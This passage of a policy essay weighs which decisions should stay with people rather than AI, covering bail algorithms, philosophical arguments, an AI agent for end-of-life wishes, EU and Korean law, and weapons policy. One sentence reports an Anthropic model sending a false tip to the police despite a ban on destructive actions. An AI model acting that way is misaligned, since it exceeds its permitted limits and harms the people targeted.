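A reviewer may also override a machine because she disagrees with the values built into it. Suppose a judge and an algorithm rank 100 defendants in the same order of risk. The algorithm recommends releasing the safest 70, and the judge releases the safest 80. More defendants will miss court dates or commit crimes as a result, but she is no worse than the algorithm at predicting who will. She accepts more misconduct so that fewer people are jailed.

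Angelova and colleagues designed their method to exclude such differences. They compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, so their finding that most judges override the algorithm badly is about prediction. The Dane County result reflects both prediction and leniency. In the hearings where the judge saw no score, the algorithm would have recommended cash bail in 36 per cent of cases, and the judge imposed it in 25 per cent. The judge may therefore have done better partly because whoever set the algorithm's threshold was too cautious, which the county could correct by moving it.

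Some experiments measure how judges respond to things other than risk. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that other researchers had given to 31 American federal judges. Versions of the appeal differed in how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Sympathy influenced the judges, but GPT-4o followed precedent regardless of sympathy, as law students had done. *Silicon Formalism* (2026), a follow-up, reports the same result for other leading models. It also describes another experiment in which judges paid little attention to the law but were not swayed by sympathy either, so the effect of sympathy in the first experiment may not hold for judges in general.

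Posner and Saran treat sympathy as legally irrelevant, so on their view the judges' response to it is an error. Someone who thinks courts should show mercy could see that response as a human judge's contribution. The experiment can show that the judges and the model differ, but not which of them a court should prefer.

Even where a reviewer's value judgement is welcome, it matters whose values the reviewer applies. A doctor who asks a violinist how much she would mind losing some of her hearing can correct a system that uses one treatment threshold for everybody, but a radiologist who never meets her can only replace the designers' trade-off with his own. Reviewers also differ from one another, as judges do when they sentence the same hypothetical case, so a claimant's outcome depends partly on the luck of getting a lenient or a strict official.

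Accuracy studies reveal little about decisions that people can only make by weighing considerations, because researchers need right answers to score decisions. Sometimes those answers are themselves human judgements. *Beyond accuracy* counts a model's label as correct if it matches one that a person assigned, and acknowledges that the person may have been wrong. Much of the scoring in the GPT-4 trial also depended on expert graders' opinions. Where no such answer exists, a study can still show how readily people defer, but not whether a reviewer improves or worsens the decision. The trials did not test whether people defer more on questions of value, but there is some reason to expect it. A radiologist who accepts a wrong suggestion may find out when the tumour grows, while an official who approves an excessive penalty gets no such correction.

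### Someone to answer

A reviewer gives the people affected by a decision someone to question, whether or not she improves accuracy. Researchers have measured how judges behave when others may blame them, which is a narrower question. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive a recommendation. In borderline cases, a recommendation to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent. Albright thinks the recommendations may have made mistakes less damaging for the judges, who could point to the algorithm if a defendant they had released committed a crime.

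Elections have a similar effect in the other direction. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that judges were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain high-risk defendants just before a re-election vote, and returned to their usual practice soon after it. The rate of misconduct hardly changed, so answering to voters affected whom the judges jailed but did not make their decisions noticeably more accurate.

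If judges use recommendations to shield themselves from blame, a person in the loop provides less accountability than the arrangement is meant to provide. An organisation can also hold someone accountable without having her approve every case. A benefits office could name an official who must explain the software's decisions to claimants, publish its error rate and suspend it if the rate rises too far. If case-by-case review adds 30 mistakes per 1,000 decisions, naming such an official instead would provide accountability without those extra mistakes.

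### Acceptance by the people affected

People may object to a machine's decision even when it is as accurate as a person's. In 2018 the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray reported nine studies in which people generally disliked machines making moral decisions about driving, law, medicine and war. The dislike persisted even when the decisions turned out well. It weakened when the machine only gave advice, which suggests that a human reviewer makes a system more acceptable.

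In a newer survey, reported in *Position*, Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) asked 150 Americans to choose between three equally accurate kinds of AI: one that reasons like a thoughtful person, one that reasons in an unfamiliar way and one that cannot explain itself. A human decision-maker was not an option. Clear majorities preferred the first kind in 5 of 16 areas, including bail, the allocation of medical resources and military targeting. Few people cared which kind forecast the weather. Describing the first kind as reasoning like a "thoughtful, informed person" probably made it more attractive. The survey suggests that in serious matters people want reasons they can recognise, which a machine might be able to supply.

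People do not always prefer human judgement. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno cite experiments in which people followed advice more closely when they believed it came from an algorithm, and others in which people rejected an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. Most of these findings concern optional advice, so they may not apply to refusals, which a claimant cannot ignore.

Acceptance is valuable because people who trust a court or a benefits office are more likely to cooperate with it. But it can come from a misunderstanding. A claimant may accept a refusal because he believes an official considered his case, when she had 200 files to approve that day and spent ten seconds on his.

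## Which decisions should stay with people

Ten seconds of an official's attention do little for a claimant, yet many people would object more strongly if a machine refused him on its own. Philosophers and lawyers have proposed several rules for when a person should decide. Four cases help to compare them:

- A hospital needs to know whether a spot on a scan is a tumour.
- A court has to sentence a man for burglary.
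- A commander is considering a missile strike on a building where enemy fighters seem to be sheltering, with civilians nearby.
- A hospital has to decide whether to try to restart the heart of a dying patient who can no longer speak.

| People should keep decisions that... | Tumour scan | Burglary sentence | Missile strike | Dying patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| have high stakes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
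| nobody can undo | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| nobody can check | No | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| are hard choices | No | Sometimes | Sometimes | Often |
| involve a duty to a particular person | Perhaps | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
| need democratic authority | No | For the range of penalties | For the use of force | For public funding |

### Stakes and reversibility

High stakes are a good reason to spend more on a decision. If a human review costs £50 and prevents one mistake in every 1,000 cases, each mistake prevented costs £50,000. That is a low price for preventing a death but far too much for preventing a late parcel. But if a reviewer adds mistakes, as most of the bail judges did, the review does more harm when the stakes are higher.

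In *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?* (2023), the philosopher Atay Kozlovski rejects the rule because we already let AI systems trade shares, assess loans and drive cars. An implanted defibrillator is a clearer counterexample. It monitors the heart of someone at risk of cardiac arrest and gives an electric shock when it detects a dangerous rhythm. Nobody wants a person to have to approve the shock, because the patient could die while a doctor decided.

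Reversibility seems a better test, because people can appeal against a reversible mistake and designers can learn from it. However, doing nothing may be just as final as acting. A person can die while their defibrillator waits for approval to deliver a shock. Reversing a decision also often fails to undo the harm. A family wrongly refused housing benefit may get the money a year later but still not get back the home they lost.

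The rule works better as advice about what a machine should do while it waits for a person. If one option keeps the others open and does little harm, the machine can take it and call someone. A bank's software, for example, can hold a suspicious payment for an hour instead of cancelling it or letting it through, but the commander has no such option once the missile is in the air.

### Whether anyone can check the answer

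A hospital can find out whether an AI system reads scans well enough by comparing its readings with later biopsies. Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026), in *The Open-Box Fallacy*, argue that an organisation's permission to use an AI system should depend on this sort of evidence, even if nobody fully understands how the system works. Hospitals let surgeons operate on the basis of examinations, supervised practice and results, without needing a theory of how surgeons think, and they can withdraw that permission.

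Konrad and colleagues want approval to cover one specific use, because a model may be good at one task and bad at a similar one. They cite an experiment in which AI helped management consultants with many tasks but made them 19 percentage points less likely to solve a harder problem correctly.

Konrad and colleagues recognise three kinds of check. A proof assistant can verify a proof, a clinical trial can measure how often a diagnosis is right, and an institution can give reasons for a decision and hear appeals against it. The last kind makes the rule much more permissive. An appeal court can check whether a judge considered the right factors, but not whether two years is the correct sentence for a burglary. If a right of appeal is a sufficient check, the rule could allow a machine to pass sentence too. They partly guard against this by saying that passing their checks only allows an institution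 to consider using a system, and does not oblige it to.

Without institutional checks, the rule reserves for people some decisions that hardly matter, such as which music to play in a lift. It can also release decisions that people should keep. A court can check a forecast of whether the burglar will offend again, but even a perfect forecast would not show what punishment he deserves for what he has already done. The missile strike involves both kinds of judgement. Investigators may be able to establish afterwards whether fighters were in the building, but not whether killing them was worth the civilian deaths.

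### Hard choices

Like Chang, Kozlovski would leave hard choices, in which the options are on a par, to people. He says that in ordinary decisions we look for the best answer, as detectives do. In hard choices there is no best answer to find, and we are more like authors writing the next line of our own story.

This argument is persuasive for the dying patient, if she can still be asked or has left instructions. She may have to choose between a few more weeks with her family and a quieter death, and her choice reflects something about what her life has been for.

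Kozlovski extends his argument to companies and whole societies, but the argument is weaker when some people decide for others, as a transplant board does. When a judge is torn between sentencing a burglar to three years or four, her decision shapes the burglar's life rather than her own.

The rule also misses grave decisions that are easy. The law may leave no real doubt that a man who has murdered twelve people should go to prison for life, but anyone who thinks a burglar is entitled to a human judge will presumably think the murderer is too.

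### Duties between particular people

That intuition fits better with the view of the philosopher Christine Susienka. Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, argues that judges owe something to defendants, doctors to patients, and citizens to one another, which they fail to give when they leave a life-changing decision to AI. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Respecting someone's dignity includes taking seriously what a decision will mean for that person's life.
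2. In some relationships, the person with authority has a duty to show this respect.
3. Showing it requires someone who appreciates what is at stake to make the decision and communicate it.
4. An AI system cannot do this, even if it always reaches the same answer as a human expert.

On this view, a defendant who receives the same sentence a good judge would have chosen can still complain that nobody took responsibility for choosing it. Susienka adds that people who hand over such decisions lose some of their capacity for moral judgement.

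The tumour scan shows the difficulty with the third step. Suppose a radiologist misses 30 of every 1,000 cancers and an AI system misses 20. If she relies on her own reading out of duty to her patients, she misses ten more cancers in every 1,000. Her duty of care therefore seems to require using the system. She can still explain the result to each patient and discuss what to do, so the duty to communicate a decision need not include a duty to work out every part of it unaided.

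Sentencing is a stronger case for Susienka, because the judge expresses a community's condemnation as well as calculating a penalty. Yet a judge with forty cases to hear in a morning may not show any defendant much respect. Requiring a human judge makes this respect possible, but the court also has to give the judge enough time. Susienka treats weapons as a separate subject, and her rule offers little guidance on the missile strike, since the commander has no prior relationship with the people in the building. Still, it would be odd to conclude that the decision to kill them needs less human thought than a burglar's sentence.

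She does not offer a fixed list of reserved decisions, and wants the public to work one out together.

### Democratic authority

The legal scholar Nicholas Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, starts from the public's authority. He divides the decisions of American government agencies into three types:

- Routine cases apply fairly definite criteria to one person, as when an official decides whether a medical condition counts as a disability.
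- Technical rules, such as a limit on air pollution, combine scientific evidence with economic analysis and some policy judgement.
- Value-laden trade-offs divide reasonable people even when the science is settled, as when an agency weighs privacy against security.

Caputo expects AI to help a great deal with routine cases and to make technical rules easier to examine. He would not let it settle value-laden trade-offs, because technical ability cannot give a decision democratic legitimacy. He warns of "values laundering", in which a moral choice is presented as a neutral calculation.

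Suppose a pollution rule would cost $900 million and prevent 100 deaths. It passes a cost-benefit test if the agency values preventing a death at $10 million, but fails at $8 million. Software that reports only "benefits exceed costs" hides the choice between those figures. Caputo would have the software show legislators how the result changes with the value chosen, so that they can debate that value themselves.

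This is a good reason to keep software from choosing the figure, but it also applies to civil servants. They are unelected too, and Caputo acknowledges that Congress often cannot or will not say how it wants them to make such trade-offs. The decision lacks authorisation, and having a person make it instead of software does not change that.

A democratic vote is not always enough, either. If a parliament ordered hospitals to follow a machine's decision on whether to resuscitate each patient, the machine would have democratic authority, but patients would lose a choice that most people think belongs to them. The rule is more useful for deciding who should set a general standard, such as the maximum penalty for burglary, than for deciding who should apply it.

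### The case for machine decisions

All these rules assume that a person's decision is worth having, but people are inconsistent, get tired and make mistakes that are hard to trace. Caputo points out that when one of thousands of officials has an unusual bias, a successful appeal corrects one decision and may not change how that official decides the next. Correcting a shared system, by contrast, changes every later case.

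Mistakes in a shared system are also easier to find. An auditor who reads 2,000 files from one system can estimate its error rate quite precisely. If 1,000 officials made those decisions, the auditor would have two files from each, too few to tell which officials are careless. But an undetected fault in a shared system affects everybody.

Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, drew a strong conclusion from comparisons like these in his 2020 article *A Right to a Human Decision*. He considered four possible grounds for such a right:

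- People might be more accurate across the whole population.
- The person affected might have an interest in taking part and hearing reasons.
- A machine's decision might be too poorly reasoned, or treat people as members of groups instead of as individuals.
- Machine decisions might harm people other than those they concern.

Huq found that none of these justifies a general right to a human decision. Human officials also generalise from past cases, and they often give poor reasons or none. He proposed instead a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which people could enforce in court to address unfair procedure, invasions of privacy and discrimination in the design of the system.

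Some errors in a system's risk estimates are easy to test for. Suppose a system gives 1,000 defendants from each of two districts a 20 per cent chance of missing their court date. If 200 from the first district miss it and only 100 from the second, the system overestimates the risk for people in the second. A defendant from the second district could use these figures to challenge the system's estimate. Challenging a judge's private impression would be much harder.

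A right to calibration in this statistical sense would be too weak by itself. If 20 per cent of all defendants miss their court date, a system that gives everyone a score of 20 per cent is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the court identify who is likely to turn up. Huq's right would help a defendant show that a forecast is wrong, but somebody still has to decide how much risk justifies locking a person up.

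Huq has the stronger argument where a decision is mainly a prediction and the machine has a better record than the available people. Each use needs its own evidence of that better record, since the algorithm in Dane County would probably have made more mistakes than the judge. His argument is weaker against Susienka, because she objects to machine sentencing even when the machine makes no mistakes.

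### People set the limits and machines apply them

In many decisions, people can choose the aims and the acceptable risks, and a machine can apply them to each case. The defibrillator already works this way. The patient decides whether she wants shocks at all, her doctor sets the heart rate above which the device should act, and the device responds within seconds. When there is time, a system can also refer unusual cases to a person.

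Someone must also be able to withdraw permission. Konrad and colleagues recommend setting the conditions for this in advance and naming the person who must act on them. A benefits office might commit to suspending its software if more than 2 per cent of refusals in a month turn out to be wrong. Without such a commitment, officials may keep finding reasons to wait for more data.

This design lets people decide the questions of value without slowing every case down, but it can fail in several ways.

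Applying a limit may require judgement. Anthropic banned its model from submitting anything "destructive", but the model still sent a false tip to the police. The laws of war forbid an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. A commander could instead give a machine a fixed limit, such as three expected civilian deaths. But three deaths may be excessive when the target is a parked lorry and not when it is a rocket launcher about to fire on a town. To cover every case, the commander would have to rank all possible targets before seeing any of them.

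Limits can also conflict. A screening clinic might tell its system to recall every woman with more than a 2 per cent chance of cancer, and to recall no more than 500 women out of 10,000. If 700 are above 2 per cent, the system has to choose which rule to break, a decision the clinic thought it had kept for itself.

Many strikes that each respect the limit may add up to a death toll nobody approved. If the limit is three expected civilian deaths per strike, 200 strikes could kill 600 civilians. A faster system makes this more likely, because it can find and attack more targets in a week. The commander therefore needs a limit on the total as well as on each strike.

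The system that applies the limits may change. If a supplier updates the model behind a benefits system, borderline claimants may start to lose their claims even though the written criteria are the same. Caputo proposes requiring an agency to go through a public procedure when an update is large enough to amount to a rule change.

People's aims also change. A patient who wanted shocks from an implanted defibrillator at sixty may not want them when she is dying of cancer at seventy. Doctors can switch off the shocks, but some dying patients have received them repeatedly because nobody raised the question in time.

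### An AI agent as a proxy for the dying

In advance care planning, people try to set limits of this kind for their own death by recording which treatments they would want if they could no longer decide. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025) tested whether an AI agent could apply such wishes. They recruited 15 people in Singapore, aged 41 to 68, most of whom had experienced serious illness themselves or in their families.

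Each participant told the GPT-4o-based agent which daily activities mattered most, what the goals of care should be, and how much pain and expense they would accept for a longer life. They then imagined five situations, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life with relatives quarrelling at the bedside. For each, they said whether they would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if their heart stopped, and only then saw the agent's recommendation and its reasons. Their feedback was added to the agent's instructions for the next round.

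Participants said they agreed with the agent in 65 of 75 cases (87 per cent), but in nine of those they had first chosen the opposite. The agent therefore matched their first choice in 56 cases (75 per cent). Based on the published answers, a fixed rule of choosing CPR in the two situations with the best outlook and no CPR in the other three would have matched 53. This rule was chosen with hindsight, but the comparison suggests that the agent's knowledge of each person added little.

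The nine changes of mind are hard to interpret. The agent may have helped people see what they really wanted, and one participant said it gave her words for her feelings. It may also have talked them into changing their minds. A real patient who needed a proxy would be unconscious, so nobody could ask whether she found the agent's reasons convincing.

Nine of the 15 participants changed at least one preset preference during the exercise. One cut her ratings for pain and cost from 5 to 1 after imagining a long stay in a nursing home. If people revise their limits within a single workshop, a form they completed twenty years ago may be a poor guide to what they want now. Another participant wanted CPR in most situations, even though she knew it seldom works, so that her children would know they had tried. An agent could respect that wish only if she thought to explain it.

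Human proxies have serious faults too. Sim and colleagues cite evidence that they misrepresent patients' wishes in about a third of cases, and six of the 15 participants had nobody they trusted to act for them. One man's mother had wanted a quiet death, but he panicked in her final hours and told the doctor the wrong thing. The agent's 75 per cent is not directly comparable with the human figure because the agent had received detailed answers from the same person minutes earlier.

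Participants disagreed about what such an agent should be allowed to do. Some wanted it to help them think or to start a difficult conversation with their parents. One would have trusted it over her doctor and relatives to refuse CPR, while others wanted a person to approve whatever it recommended. The results support using an agent to record a patient's wishes and reasons and present them to the doctor, but they are much too limited to support letting it decide alone.

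### What European and South Korean law requires

Legislators have mostly tried to secure human oversight in general, instead of listing decisions that only people may make. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it, as the European Commission's *Article 14* sets out. The article does not require a person to approve every decision, so it may be enough for someone to monitor the system and intervene when necessary. The rules are stricter for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work.

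These duties do not apply yet. The EU postponed them in an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in areas such as hiring, credit and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) attributes the delay partly to the bodies writing the technical standards, which missed their deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one of the standards, on quality management.

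A hospital's scan-reading software will therefore come under Article 14 later than a court's sentencing software. According to the Act's preamble, AI may support judges, but a human must make the final decision. The preamble guides interpretation of the Act and is not binding by itself.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an older EU law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

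The EU's Court of Justice narrowed an apparent loophole in the word "solely", which was that a company could have a clerk sign whatever the computer recommends. The case, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A woman was refused a loan after SCHUFA gave the lender negative information about her. SCHUFA told her roughly how it calculated scores but kept the factors and their weights secret, and said that its customers made the decisions. The lender could not have explained the score either, because it did not have the details.

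The Court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that this conclusion rested on the finding that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. A lender that refused only half the applicants with low scores, after reading their files, would probably fall outside the ruling. Under the judgment, a decision can therefore count as automated even when a person formally makes it, depending on what that person actually contributes. As Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains, the Court also held that Article 22 prohibits such decisions in principle, so it applies even if nobody invokes it.

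The EU may soon change the GDPR's rules on automated decisions. In 2025 the Commission proposed letting companies use such decisions for contracts even where a person could have decided instead. The member states agreed their negotiating position on the wider package on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The change was still a proposal in late October (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*), so the existing Article 22 continues to apply.

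South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, well before the EU's equivalent duties. Operators of "high-impact" AI, in fields such as health care, hiring and lending, must provide for human supervision, manage risks and be able to explain results as far as technically possible. The government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The Act, like the EU's, exempts military systems.

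### Weapons and nuclear use

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense revised in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a human in the loop, so a commander can exercise judgement by choosing the area, time and type of target, and then let the weapon select and attack targets by itself. Senior officials must review most such weapons before development and again before the military uses them.

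The Pentagon's directive does not define the "appropriate" level of human judgement because the right level depends on the weapon. A ship under attack may have seconds to shoot down an incoming missile, and letting its guns fire automatically puts few civilians at risk. Before a strike on a building, however, the commander often has time to look again, and a mistake could kill a family. This flexibility is reasonable, but it also lets the Pentagon lower the level of human judgement without asking anyone else.

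States have gone further on nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use them. Britain and France made similar commitments that year. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

Nearly all the proposed rules support leaving the decision to launch nuclear weapons with people. A launch has enormous stakes and can't be undone, and nobody can gather a record of past launches to test a machine on. An incident in 1983 suggests that a person might also catch a machine's mistake. A Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm because he thought a real attack would involve far more missiles and he did not trust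 the new system. He was right, although one good guess doesn't show that officers usually guess well.

The pledges are political promises that other countries cannot easily verify. The wording agreed by Biden and Xi also covers only the decision itself. A president with ten minutes to respond to an AI system's warning would formally be in control, but might have no independent way to tell whether the warning was true. The American promise is better in this respect because it also covers the information that reaches the president.

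### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 a dispute over who may set such limits reached the American courts. Anthropic asked for assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk.

On 25 September, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk (the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). In August, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for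 the company's speech. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

The government can argue that elected leaders and the officers under them should decide how to defend the country, because they answer to voters and courts. A missile manufacturer does not choose the targets. If a supplier could forbid certain uses, or alter its model during a war, it would have a power over military decisions that voters never gave it.

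Anthropic can reply that a supplier is free to refuse work it thinks dangerous or wrong, and that the government is free to buy from someone else. The company also knows a lot about how its models fail. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in February that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, though he did not rule out such weapons in the future.

The two restrictions have different justifications. Tests can help settle whether a model can tell a fighter from a farmer, and a developer's evidence deserves weight. Many people would object to mass surveillance even if the system never made a mistake. Anthropic has no special expertise on whether such surveillance is acceptable, but it does not need any to decline to take part.

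The courts had to decide whether the designations were lawful, not how much human control a weapon needs. A contract would bind only the parties that signed it, and the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive. Congress could pass a law setting a limit that applied to the military whichever company's model it used.
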